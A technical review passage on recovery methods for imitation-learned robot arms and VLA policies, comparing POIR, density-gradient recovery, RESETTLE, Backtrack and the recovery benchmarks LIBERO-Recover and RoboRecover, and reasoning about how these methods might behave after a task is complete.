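A completion detector can stop a robot only if it detects that the task is done. Other safeguards work without detecting completion. They check for signs that the robot has left its training coverage and move it back towards something the teacher demonstrated. Two methods from 2022 and 2023 did this with simple cloned policies, and one from October 2026 does it with current VLAs. Their experiments all concern problems that arise before the robot succeeds, so any conclusion about the post-completion phase is an inference.

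### A planner that prefers familiar states

Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, combined behaviour cloning with a planner in a method called POIR. The planner relies on a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It scores each predicted state s with the reward

r(s) = −min ‖s − sₑ‖,

where the minimum runs over all demonstrated states sₑ. The reward is zero at any demonstrated state and falls as the distance to the nearest one grows.

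At every step, the planner does the following:

1. It starts 4,000 imagined runs from the current state and assigns each to one of 27 cloned policies and one of 27 world models.
2. In each run, the cloned policy proposes an action, the planner adds random noise, and the world model predicts the result. This repeats until the run is five steps long.
3. The planner adds up the rewards in each run.
4. The robot executes the first action of the best run, and the planner starts again from the new observation. (The full version averages the first actions of several of the best runs.)

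The 27 policies started training from different random weights, so they tend to agree near the demonstrations and differ elsewhere. This gives the planner more varied options when the robot is off course. POIR's planner runs all the time, though it changes the robot's behavior little in familiar states. POIR therefore has no alarm to trigger recovery and no step that hands control back afterward.

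The reward is no higher at the end of a demonstration than at its beginning, so progress has to come from the cloned policies. Cideron and colleagues tested this with a variant of the reward that penalises disagreement among the cloned policies instead of distance. The robot never completed a task when the planner had to choose among random actions, or when it was trained by reinforcement learning on this reward alone.

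### Wider starting positions and noisy movements

The tests used a simulated arm and three tasks: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin, and fitting a square nut over a rod. For each task, one skilled operator had recorded 200 demonstrations. The arm's starting joint positions had a standard deviation of 0.02 in the demonstrations and up to 0.4 in the tests. At 0.4, the hand could start at either side of the table.

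The table compares the average action of the 27 cloned policies to POIR with the disagreement reward. In online training, the robot collected up to 500,000 steps in the altered environment, and only the world models learned from those steps.

| Task | Spread of starts | Cloned policies (%) | POIR, demonstrations only (%) | POIR, with online training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube | 0.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
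| Lift the cube | 0.1 | 85 | 77 | 90 |
| Lift the cube | 0.4 | 30 | 22 | 52 |
| Can in bin | 0.02 | 87 | 96 | 92 |
| Can in bin | 0.1 | 38 | 75 | 83 |
| Can in bin | 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| Nut on rod | 0.02 | 62 | 72 | 72 |
| Nut on rod | 0.1 | 22 | 33 | 38 |
| Nut on rod | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

With demonstrations alone, the planner helped a lot on the can task but did slightly worse than the cloned policies in two of the three lifting tests. Online training more than made up for that shortfall. The policies and the reward stayed the same, so the gain must come from better predictions, which suggests that the world model had been the weak part.

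The distance reward did best after online training. At the widest spread, it reached nearly 60% success on the can task, about three times the rate of Discriminator-Actor-Critic. It was about 50 percentage points ahead of the cloned policies on both the can and cube tasks. It also helped when the simulator added random noise to every movement. At a noise level of 0.1, its lead over the cloned policies was 25 to 35 points on the can task and nearly 15 on the nut task, where it had no lead without noise.

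*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025), a later method, gives more direct evidence about the world model. It uses the features that the policy extracts from camera images to measure distance to the demonstrations, and adjusts an action when this distance passes a threshold. Sun and Song trained the world model on demonstrations and on runs by partly trained policies, including failures. On a difficult task in which the robot hangs up a tool, the success rate rose as they added such runs, up to about 300. The final rate was 39%, compared with 27% for the cloned policy and 30% when the extra data came from demonstrations with artificial noise.

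Sun and Song also found that the robot can stall if the threshold is too low. It got stuck while inserting the hook, presumably because the constant pull towards known states left it little freedom to continue the task. They say their method corrects only short-term, local deviations.

### Retries with and without contact

When a cloned policy in the POIR experiments missed an object, it usually carried on as though it were holding it. With POIR, the arm sometimes rose without the object, came back down and grasped it on the second attempt, without needing a demonstration of this recovery. A likely explanation is that a raised hand with the cube still on the table is far from every demonstrated state, and the nearest demonstrated states have the hand lower.

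Cideron and colleagues contrast this with a video of Discriminator-Actor-Critic on the lifting task after five million training steps. The arm kept retrying without touching the cube. This agent had been trained with an absorbing state, the fix that helped the lander, so learning a value for the time after the episode ends did not prevent the loop. The paper doesn't explain the behaviour. It also doesn't report how many times either method retried, so the videos show only that both kinds of retrying occur. To tell them apart, a test has to record whether an attempt changes anything, such as whether the gripper touches the cube.

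### Following the density of the demonstrations

Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, need no world model. They worked with a real arm and a fixed camera, and trained a network E that turns each image into a point in three-dimensional space. Training made the network satisfy, as nearly as possible,

E(s′) = E(s) + a,

where action a leads from image s to image s′. If the hand moves two centimetres to the left, the point should do the same, so in effect the network learns where the hand is.

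A second network estimates the density ρ(z), which is high at points z that the teacher's hand often visited. Its inputs are whether the gripper is open and the first image of the run, which shows where the object is. It doesn't receive the current image, because it could then infer the hand's position and assign all the density to that point.

The recovery action is η∇ρ(z), a small movement in the direction in which the density rises most steeply. Because a shift of the point corresponds to a movement of the hand, the robot can execute this gradient directly. The final action is a mixture,

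w · π(s) + (1 − w) · η∇ρ(z),

where π(s) is the cloned policy's action. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the density, so control passes back to the policy gradually.

For a single bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient is ρ(z)(μ − z)/σ². It is strongest one standard deviation from the centre and about 450 times weaker at four, so a hand far from the centre gets almost no push back. Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*, point out this problem in their own density-based method and rescale the gradient so that recovery is faster from further away.

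Reichlin and colleagues tested two tasks. In the first, the arm had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one. In the second, it had to put its fingertip into the small cylinder and push it to the larger one.

| Test | Cloned policy (%) | With recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and drop: grasped | 25 | 70 |
| Pick and drop: dropped in target | 25 | 55 |
| Training actions shifted by one step: grasped | 0 | 70 |
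| Training actions shifted by one step: dropped in target | 0 | 50 |
| Hand displaced at the start: grasped | 30 | 100 |
| Hand displaced at the start: dropped in target | 10 | 70 |
| Pushing: completed | 20 | 25 |

In the shifted test, the policy learned from recordings in which every action was one step off from its image, as if the camera lagged. The policy never succeeded without recovery, but recovery restored most of the performance. Recovery also did well when the experimenters moved the hand before the run, the disturbance it suits best.

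The pushing task hardly improved. The first task used 20 runs per condition, and if the pushing task did too, the difference is a single run. The density covers only the hand's position, so the method can't detect that the cylinder has slipped out of place. This probably matters more when the robot pushes an object than when it holds one.

Gao and colleagues address this limitation by estimating the density of points on the object. Another network converts the object's desired motion into arm movements. They report a 77.7% improvement over the cloned policy when objects were in unfamiliar places. But the arm may not be able to follow the direction in which density rises. Their planner allows for this only by delaying the object's planned motion until the hand has had time to reach the object.

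### An alarm for disagreement

Both older methods measure how near the robot is to the demonstrations. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the policy is consistent. Many VLAs generate an action chunk from random noise, so they can produce different chunks for the same observation. RESETTLE samples two chunks at each decision and measures the distance between them, usually giving more weight to the earlier actions. It raises an alarm when, at two decisions in a row, this distance exceeds its 95th percentile on the training data.

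RESETTLE then searches successful demonstrations of the same task for the frame most similar to the current image. It moves the arm one control step towards the pose recorded with that frame, with a small learned adjustment for the scene, and hands back control. If the adjustment is too large or points too far away from the recorded pose, the system discards it.

On LIBERO-Plus, which alters LIBERO's scenes, instructions and starting poses in 10,030 test cases, RESETTLE raised the success rate of QwenPI, a VLA, from 80.2% to 84.6%. Two other policies improved from 70.0% to 73.7% and from 49.3% to 58.0%. As with POIR, the gains were largest for unusual starting poses, where QwenPI rose from 61.0% to 82.4%. On a real arm, average scores over four tasks rose from 66.7% to 78.8% for one policy and from 86.3% to 92.9% for another.

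The next table shows the share of runs in which the alarm went off at least once. Ranges cover the seven kinds of alteration in LIBERO-Plus. The alarm in the last row measures distance from the demonstrations and takes its threshold from successful runs.

| Alarm and policy | Failed runs with an alarm (%) | Successful runs with an alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, QwenPI | 78–100 | 9–43 |
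| Disagreement, FastWAM | 42–75 | 8–13 |
| Disagreement, LDA (another benchmark) | 47 | 30 |
| Disagreement, SmolVLA (another benchmark) | 24 | 8 |
| Distance in image features, QwenPI | 15–29 | 6–18 |

Distance from the demonstrations was a poor warning of failure for QwenPI. When the instructions had changed, the distance alarm went off slightly more often in successful runs than in failed ones. A policy trained on broad data can work well some way from any particular demonstration, so this distance may not reliably indicate whether the policy is likely to fail.

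Disagreement worked much better for QwenPI, but this result did not hold for every policy. About three quarters of SmolVLA's failures produced no alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts runs that need no help. With the threshold at the 85th percentile, QwenPI's success rate under camera noise was 79.5%, below the 86.2% it achieved with no recovery.

### Wrong but consistent

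Chen and colleagues describe seven failed runs in which recovery never began because the sampled actions agreed. In one, the robot put the butter down outside the basket. In others, it picked up the wrong object, gripped a pot in an unsuitable place, or otherwise didn't follow the instruction. Some failures involved contact, such as knocking a bowl out of position or jamming one against a drawer. Two samples from the same policy can easily share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the movement is right.

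In seven other runs, the alarm went off but the robot still failed. In one, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, and recovery started only after the arm had moved on. In another, the arm headed for a wine bottle when it should have opened a drawer, and small corrections to its pose did not change its course. Two runs reached the step limit after failed grasps. Chen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each problem is.

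### If the same methods ran after success

None of the three papers reports what its robot did after completing a task, so what follows is inference, using the cup robot and the hypothetical car as test cases.

The methods should help most against slow drift. If the arm drifts away from a filled shelf, the nearest demonstrated state is probably the last frame of some recording, and moving back there would be sensible. But if the recordings stop on success, that frame has no next action, and the robot could enter a return loop like the car's. Handing back control after a single step, as RESETTLE does, could make the problem worse. If an alarm went off every time the car reached 12, the car would alternate between 12 and 11 and never get back to its destination at 10.

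POIR would not stop the car either, because its planner can only choose among candidate runs, and none is likely to stay in place. Beyond position 10, its reward favours the slowest candidates, but every cloned policy outputs a movement of +1. With a noise of 0.2, a movement of zero is five standard deviations from that. Choosing the best of 4,000 five-step runs would reduce the average movement to about +0.5, so the car would leave its destination at half speed. Neural networks would differ from one another more than these straight-line policies do, and one of them might output a stop or a reversal, which the planner could then select.

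A robot can also undo its task without leaving familiar states. If the cup robot takes the cup down along the path it used to put it up, it passes only through positions the teacher visited, and POIR's distance reward stays at its maximum. The block-sorting robot broke up its finished order with swaps that appeared in its demonstrations, as did all six orders of the blocks. An alarm that compared single images with the demonstrations might not have gone off during any of the 31 swaps in the longest run. A disagreement alarm might not have gone off either, because the policy was good at choosing the next swap. The car's policy is an extreme case, since two samples would agree even at position 500.

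A matching image doesn't guarantee that the robot can get back to the matching state. If the arm knocks the cup off the shelf and the cup rolls out of view, the closest frame may be one in which the arm has just let go, but moving the arm to that pose won't put the cup back on the shelf. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a retrieved frame is "not a certificate of physical reachability".

In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) choose the target by predicted usefulness instead of similarity. Before a run, their VLA generates a series of images of how the task should progress. A separate network learns from trials which image, used as a goal, leads to success after a given failure. On LIBERO tasks with one disturbance per run, success rose from 56.3% to 74.0% when the system was given the time of the disturbance, and to 64.4% when it had to detect the disturbance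 itself. These trials also started before the task had succeeded, and they excluded damage the robot could not reverse.

World models have another difficulty after success. In most demonstration frames with the hand near the shelf, the cup is in the gripper and moves with it. A model trained on those frames might predict that withdrawing the open hand will pull the cup off the shelf, so the planner could keep the hand where it is. More experience could correct the prediction, as it did for POIR, but only if the practice runs continue after the cup is in place.

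Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a rule in *Imagining Recovery* that would at least protect finished work. They warn that returning to a frame retrieved from a demonstration can undo progress, so their method accepts a recovery target only if it preserves every subgoal already achieved. The method also requires the policy's continuation from the target to be familiar, and it moves displaced objects back where necessary. On long LIBERO tasks with disturbances, it raised the success rate of π0.5 from 43.5% to 88.2%, or to an estimated 81.9% if the arm has to put the objects back itself.

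After the task is complete, the first requirement would rule out taking the cup down again, because only states with the cup on the shelf would qualify. The second requirement would then be hard to meet unless the teacher had kept recording after the cup was on the shelf.

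## Retracing a robot arm's path after a predicted failure

A robot can also find its way back without demonstrations, because it has just travelled the path itself. Landeg and Tambe (2026) built a controller on this idea in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*. When Backtrack predicts that a run will fail, it moves the arm backwards along its recent path and lets the policy try again. The policy is a *frozen* VLA, meaning its weights never change. The experiments measure recovery before success, so we can again only infer what Backtrack would do after completion.

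### When the arm turns back

The predictor is a small network that estimates the probability that the current run will fail. It uses the VLA's internal features, which are the numbers the VLA computes from the images and the instruction before it outputs an action. The predictor adds less than 1% to the VLA's size and makes one prediction per action chunk.

Landeg and Tambe trained a predictor for each of three VLAs on the VLA's own runs in LIBERO. They used 20,000 runs for SmolVLA, a compact model, 14,000 for π0.5 and about 8,000 for π0-FAST. They labeled every frame with the outcome of its whole run. If the robot drops a pot at step 200 and the run fails, the frames from steps 1 to 199 are also labeled as failures. Nobody has to mark when each error happened, but the predictor learns from many frames labeled as failures in which nothing had gone wrong yet.

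Four settings determine what happens next:

- The threshold is the predicted probability of failure above which the arm starts to retreat. It was 0.97 for SmolVLA, 0.99 for π0.5 and 0.90 for π0-FAST.
- The retreat length was a fixed 50 steps for π0.5. The other two retreated until the prediction fell below a second, much lower threshold, but always for at least 50 and at most 150 steps (SmolVLA) or between 25 and 100 (π0-FAST).
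- The cooldown is a period of 50 steps after hand-back in which the controller cannot start another retreat. Without it, the alarm could go off again before the policy had done anything new.
- The cap allows three retreats per run. After that, the policy continues unaided.

A cap would end the loop of the hypothetical car, but only by letting it drive away for good after the third return.

The controller reverses the arm's actual movements, not the policy's commands. If the policy commands the arm to move down two centimetres but the table stops it from moving, reversing the command would lift the arm two centimetres above where it started.

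### Long tasks gained most

The main test used LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each. LIBERO-Long contains the tasks with several steps. Each entry below gives the success rate without Backtrack and, in brackets, the change in percentage points with it. Each entry is based on 2,500 runs with Backtrack and 2,500 without.

| Suite | SmolVLA | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 61.0 (+7.4) | 94.7 (+1.6) | 85.3 (+7.1) |
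| LIBERO-Spatial | 84.6 (+5.1) | 98.2 (+0.2) | 90.9 (−0.4) |
| LIBERO-Object | 94.7 (−0.2) | 99.2 (+0.2) | 96.8 (−0.2) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 92.7 (+1.3) | 95.8 (+1.2) | 92.2 (+0.3) |

On LIBERO-Long, Backtrack removed 19% of SmolVLA's failures, 30% of π0.5's and 48% of π0-FAST's. The result for π0.5 is the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.06 to 3.14 points, and the gain was only 0.7 points on the random seeds not used to choose the settings. The other two policies gained over 7 points on those seeds as well.

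Three of the nine results on the easier suites are very small losses. A loss of 0.2 points is five runs out of 2,500, which could easily be chance. Still, π0-FAST's entire average gain comes from LIBERO-Long.

Retreating takes time, so Landeg and Tambe doubled the usual limit on LIBERO-Long from 520 to 1,040 steps, both with and without Backtrack. They isolated the effect of the extra time by checking when the runs without Backtrack first succeeded. A run that first succeeded at step 700, for example, fails under the old limit and passes under the new one. The extra 520 steps added only 2.3 to 3.7 points. Backtrack's gains are in addition to this increase, since the policies without Backtrack also had the longer limit.

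So most failing policies do not recover on their own, even with twice the time. *WorldGuide* (2026) similarly reports that training runs that continued after a first failure often entered long retry loops. It cut those runs short because the repetition could interfere with training.

It is less clear why a retreat helps where more time does not. The arm may resume from a slightly different position, the scene may have changed, or the policy may happen to sample a different action. Landeg and Tambe list all three possibilities but do not separate their effects. For π0.5, they also varied the maximum number of retreats per run. The gain was 1.9 points with a maximum of one, 2.2 with three and 1.6 with five, with only three seeds for each. Allowing more retries should help if each has an independent chance of success, but these differences are too small and uncertain to tell whether more retries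 helped.

### What stays changed after a retreat

Backtrack reverses the arm's motion, but other objects go back to their earlier positions only if the arm happens to move them there. A bowl that the arm knocked aside stays where it landed, or may move further if the arm touches it again while retracing its path.

The gripper needs its own rule. In LIBERO, the controller repeats the recorded gripper commands in reverse order, so the gripper reopens if the arm retreats past the point where it grasped an object. This is useful if the robot picked up the wrong object or has a bad grip, but if it had a good grip on the right object, it has to grasp that object again.

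The arm does not follow the reversed movements perfectly, so its own return is also inexact. The ρ used earlier for repeated returns is above zero even for the arm, and it may be 1 or more for a displaced object.

An experiment on MetaWorld, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, suggests how much a perfect return might help. The simulator can put the arm straight back into an earlier state, which no real robot can do. With SmolVLA, this instant restoration raised success by 5.7 points, while physically retracing the path with the same settings raised it by 2.8. Instant restoration is more precise and takes no time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributes.

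Long retreats can use up the steps left in a run. Three 150-step retreats take 450 steps, and covering the same ground again takes about 450 more. On LIBERO-Long, roughly 810 to 870 steps remained after the first alarm. This may explain why π0.5 lost 1.9 points with a threshold of 0.90 and retreats of 50 to 150 steps, the only tested setting that was clearly worse than no recovery. Fixed 50-step retreats at the same threshold gained 0.8 points. Landeg and Tambe suggest the same cause but note that the timing of the retreats could also matter.

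### Repairs and disruptions

Whether a recovery controller helps depends on two rates. Let S be the share of runs that succeed without it and F = 1 − S the share that fail. The controller repairs a fraction c of the failures and disrupts a fraction b of the successes. It therefore adds cF to the success rate and takes away bS, so the new rate is

S + cF − bS,

and the change is cF − bS. If c is above zero, the controller helps only when b/c is smaller than F/S.

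On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeds in 992 of every 1,000 runs and fails in eight. A controller that disrupted 1% of the successes would lose about ten runs, so it would lower the success rate even if it repaired all eight failures. On LIBERO-Long, SmolVLA succeeds in 610 of every 1,000 runs and fails in 390. Disrupting 1% of those successes would lose about six runs, but repairing 2% of the failures would recover about eight.

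π0.5 gained 0.16 points on LIBERO-Object, so the formula implies that Backtrack disrupted at most about 0.65% of the successes there, even if it repaired every failure. On LIBERO-Long, Backtrack removed a net 19% of SmolVLA's failures. If it disrupted 5% of the successes, it would have had to repair 27% of the failures to get that result.

False alarms matter only if they cause disruptions. On 2,772 held-out recorded runs, π0.5's predictor flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes at a threshold of 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 raised these rates to 96% and 6.1%. If the rates at 0.99 held on LIBERO-Object, three out of four alarms would be false because failures are so rare there.

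Many false alarms were harmless because the policy usually had time to redo what the retreat had undone. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-Long, the alarm went off at least once in 33.7% of runs, although only 14.7% fail without Backtrack. The first alarm comes before the controller has changed anything, so at least about 19% of runs were interrupted when they would have succeeded anyway. The overall success rate still rose by 7.1 points. Even if Backtrack repaired every failure, interruptions can have lowered the rate by at most 7.6 points, so at least 60% of the needlessly interrupted runs still succeeded.

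*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) found a similar imbalance with a hand-designed monitor, which goes off when the robot has taken unusually long and its motion collapses. In 400 runs without intervention, the monitor went off in all 208 failures but also in 18% of the successes. The false-alarm rate ranged from 3% on one task to 37% on another.

Retreating is also the same response to every kind of failure. A controller that could recognise the kind of failure might choose a better response, but recognising it is still difficult. The classifier in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also uses a VLA's features, and its top guess at the first alarm was correct 41% of the time on familiar tasks and 27% on new ones.

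### Whether the predictor has seen a finished task

A false alarm mostly wastes time if the task is unfinished, but it could undo the result if the task is complete, so it matters how the predictor responds to a scene where the task is already done.

Its training runs very probably ended at success. Landeg and Tambe do not say so outright, but their calculation about extra time relies on the step at which each run first succeeded, and the benchmark normally ends runs at success. Backtrack builds on the failure predictor *SAFE*, and Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) note in the *SAFE* paper that the LIBERO simulator stops a run when the robot finishes the task. The documentation of PyTorch's *LiberoWrapper* also specifies that episodes end on success, though Backtrack used a different interface.

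If so, the period after completion is as new to the predictor as it is to the policy. The last frames of successful runs show an almost finished scene and are labeled "success". Frames of an idle arm come mostly from failed runs, because successful runs end before the arm stops moving. A cup on the shelf with an idle arm in front of it resembles both, so the predictor could predict either success or failure.

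The same stopping rule makes elapsed time a clue to failure. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successful runs on LIBERO-Spatial lasted a median of 13 decisions and failed ones 28, and the number of decisions alone separated the two groups perfectly. Backtrack's predictor has no step counter, but it could still learn what scenes look like late in a run, when only failing runs are left. Some of its accuracy on recorded runs may come from this. Gu and colleagues avoided the problem in their main LIBERO comparison by scoring all runs of a task at the same step, no later than the earliest success.

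They also provide the only evidence here about what happens after a task is complete. Their real robot arm carried out 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, and each run lasted a fixed number of steps whether or not the robot had succeeded, so the training data included the time after success. In two successful runs that they show, the failure score stopped rising once the task was complete. The score is a running total, so the predictor must have detected almost no signs of failure in the finished scenes.

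This is encouraging, but two illustrated runs are too few to estimate how often it happens. The predictor was also weak on the real robot. On unfamiliar tasks, no method tested scored above 64 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Other alarms could go wrong after completion for simpler reasons. The monitor in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* looks for an arm that has stopped moving late in a run, but a robot should stop moving once it has finished. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) add up the disagreement between successive action chunks over a run, and set the alarm threshold from the final totals of successful runs. Suppose a successful run usually takes 50 decisions and reaches a total of 10, and the threshold is 12. A robot that stays just as consistent after success will set off the alarm at about the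 60th decision, only because it is still running.

### Reversing a finished placement

Suppose the cup robot has put its cup on the shelf, opened its gripper and withdrawn for 20 steps when a false alarm starts a 50-step retreat. The first 20 reversed steps bring the open hand back around the cup. The controller then replays the commands from before the release, which close the gripper. In the remaining 30 steps, the arm lifts the cup off the shelf and carries it back the way it came. If the return is a centimetre off, the hand may knock the cup over instead.

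The outcome depends heavily on how long the arm has rested before it retreats. If it had already rested for 50 steps, the same retreat would only retrace steps in which the arm was still, and the cup would stay where it was. A retreat of up to 150 steps could still reach back to the placement. The danger is greatest just after completion, or whenever the retreat lasts longer than the arm has rested.

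When the controller returns control to the policy, the robot is holding the cup in front of the shelf. The policy's training covers this situation well, so it would probably place the cup again. Another alarm could then trigger another retreat. Backtrack's cap would stop this after three retreats, leaving the policy to place the cup a final time, but if the run ended during a retreat, the cup would still be in the air.

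The formula for repairs and disruptions also applies here, where S is the share of finished tasks that would stay finished and F is the share that the policy would spoil. Ge and colleagues' dense cube-stacking policies later lost 10.3% of their successes, so S/F is about 8.7. Even if a controller on that robot repaired every lost success, it would do more harm than good if it disrupted more than 11.5% of the lasting ones. For the keypose policies, which lost 27.6%, the limit would be 38%.

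A controller that reverses only the arm is also unlikely to repair every lost success. Once a cube has fallen, the policy has to stack it again. It may well be able to, since it learned to stack cubes, but the retreat only gives it a better starting position. A rule like that of Zhang and colleagues, which protects subgoals already achieved, could block retreats from a finished task, but only if the robot can detect that the task is finished.

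### A wrench that returns to a fixed position

Withdrawing and trying again worked very well in an earlier experiment with a narrower task. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm turn a nut on a bolt with a wrench. In every round, the arm had to fit the wrench over the nut with one or two millimetres to spare, turn the nut by at least 60 degrees, and lift the wrench off. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation fitted the wrench, and fixed programs did the rest.

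Liu and colleagues found three causes of failure. Friction jams the wrench on the nut, the wrench rotates the nut out of alignment on contact, or the wrench starts from an unfamiliar position. When a second network predicts failure from the recent positions of the wrench and nut, the arm moves the wrench towards a fixed position above the nut for 15 steps, and then the learned controller resumes control.

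In 150 real attempts with three sizes of nut, the policy succeeded 139 times without recovery and 148 times with it. Recovery occurred in 2% to 14% of successful attempts, depending on the nut's size. A simpler alarm, based only on how often simulated runs still succeeded after a given time, led to 145 successes but triggered recovery more often, in 13% to 27% of successful attempts.

Small improvements count for a lot in a task that repeats. If each insertion succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of successes before the first failure is

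p / (1 − p).

For the smallest nut, recovery raised the success rate from 92% to 96%. That raises the expected number of successes before the first failure from 11.5 to 24, and the chance of 20 successes in a row from 19% to 44%. The doubling is uncertain because the two rates differ by only two successes in 50 attempts each, though trials with repeated insertions also lasted longer with recovery.

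Several features of the task suited this method. The policy's only inputs are the current and target positions of the wrench relative to the nut, so moving the wrench back restores nearly everything the policy observes. The wrench stays in the gripper throughout, and the bolt is fixed to the table, so the robot cannot drop the tool or push the bolt away. The nut can turn, but a camera system tracks it. Every training run also began from a position similar to the one above the nut. Backtrack can only return the arm to where it was some steps earlier, when it may already have been off course.

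The insertion policy also never has to choose an action after it finishes the insertion, because one of the fixed programs takes over and turns the nut as soon as the wrench is on it.

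## Starting robots from failed states to see whether they recover

Backtrack's tests began every run from a normal start, so they gave little evidence of whether a policy that seldom failed could recover. Two benchmarks from September 2026 instead start the policy in a failed state. Policies that do well from normal starts often do badly from these states. But both benchmarks use only failed states that occur before the task is complete.

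### Failures that robots produced themselves

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, collected 2,178 failed states from policies attempting 130 LIBERO tasks. Nobody moved objects or injected errors to cause the failures. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, located the moment in each video when the run went wrong, and the simulator supplied the positions of the robot and the objects. The model also proposed one of four recovery levels, which experienced robot operators checked:

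1. **Retry.** The scene has hardly changed, so the robot can repeat the action, for example after a missed grasp.
2. **Adapt.** An object has moved or turned but is still usable, so the robot needs a different grasp or approach.
3. **Restore an object.** The robot has to put an object back into a usable state before it can continue.
4. **Clear the surroundings.** Something that isn't part of the task is in the way and has to be moved first.

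At the start of a test, the simulator loads a saved state, shifts every loose object by up to 2 cm, and sets the gripper fully open or fully closed. The policy then has 520 steps, or 26 seconds, to complete the original task. Because of these changes, the test doesn't always reproduce the original failure exactly. In one case the robot had picked up a bowl instead of the cream cheese, but the test began with the gripper open and the bowl lying close to the cheese.

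Liu and colleagues trained and tested six policies. Two of them, Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy, build on models that predict video. The table gives each policy's success rate, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Retry (%) | Adapt (%) | Restore an object (%) | Clear the surroundings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48.4 | 26.4 | 14.2 | 5.1 |
| π0 | 46.8 | 23.9 | 13.6 | 4.3 |
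| π0-FAST | 40.0 | 22.9 | 16.0 | 3.9 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 15.3 | 1.3 |
| Wan2-Policy | 17.8 | 16.3 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Average | 33.1 | 21.6 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of its runs from normal starts, and GR00T completed 86.5%. Both failed more than half the time from failed states where a simple retry would have been enough. No policy succeeded at the fourth level on the largest group, which had 100 tasks. The comparison between OpenVLA-OFT and π0 is less reliable because seven of the 16 results behind it are identical to the decimal for both models, possibly because of a copying error.

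Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the extra step that harder cases require. In the cream-cheese case, the robot should have moved the bowl aside first, but it went straight for the cheese and kept hitting the bowl. In another case, a bowl blocked the way to a wine bottle, and the robot pushed the bowl around while reaching for the bottle. In both cases, the policy had trained on recovery demonstrations.

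Sometimes the robot's pose needs restoring, because a failure can leave the arm twisted or near the edge of its reach. People recording recovery demonstrations occasionally moved the arm back to a position that was easier to work from before they touched any object. Backtrack's retreat could help with a bad arm pose but usually not with a misplaced bowl. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many failures came from the arm's pose and how many from the objects.

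### The point at which a run stops recovering

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose the starting states more carefully in the second benchmark, *RoboRecover*. Three annotators watched each failed run and chose a *recovery point*, a moment when something had clearly gone wrong and the policy did not later recover unaided. The simulator recreates the state by replaying the recorded actions up to that point, and the tested policy then takes over with a full new allowance of steps.

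The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in LIBERO and 1,000 in RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. On each platform, 200 scenarios are for testing. All the RoboTwin failures arose naturally. Policies seldom fail in LIBERO, so most scenarios there come from runs in which Li and colleagues added random noise to the first 150 movements, or from failures that a person created by remote control.

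| Platform | Policy | Normal start (%) | Recovery point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.8 | 48.0 |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy | 97.8 | 52.1 |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.8 | 54.0 |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 94.2 | 64.4 |
| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.7 | 46.8 |
| LIBERO | π0 | 85.2 | 37.8 |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.8 | 59.5 |
| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.0 | 49.3 |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.3 | 43.2 |
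| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.3 | 49.8 |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.7 | 33.0 |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 34.5 | 32.6 |

The average drop was 44 percentage points on LIBERO and 16 on RoboTwin. UnifoLM was the best LIBERO policy from normal starts but fourth from recovery points, where π0.5 led by more than ten points.

The size of the drop partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if four of the tested policies together succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts, which removed the easiest and hardest cases. The rates therefore don't show how often a robot recovers from an average mistake. A small drop can also mean that a policy was weak to begin with, as with π0.5 on RoboTwin.

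Each scenario has two labels. The *stage* is the part of the task that the robot has to resume:

- approach: reaching for the right object or place again
- contact: getting a proper grip again
- move: carrying or moving the object properly
- place: bringing it to its target

The *deviation type* is what went wrong. The robot may be acting on the wrong target or be in the wrong pose relative to an object. It may have lost its grip or some earlier progress, which Li and colleagues call stage rollback. Or its own actions may have changed the scene so that the old plan no longer fits.

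On LIBERO, the six policies' average success rate, weighted by the number of scenarios, was lowest for scene changes (37%), followed by stage rollback (46%), wrong pose (54%) and wrong target (60%). By stage, it was 43% for contact, 48% for approach, 56% for place and 62% for move, although only 12 scenarios concern contact. The hardest combination was approaching an object after a scene change, at 31%. On RoboTwin, excluding two groups with four or fewer scenarios, the average was lowest for approaching again after stage rollback, at 33%.

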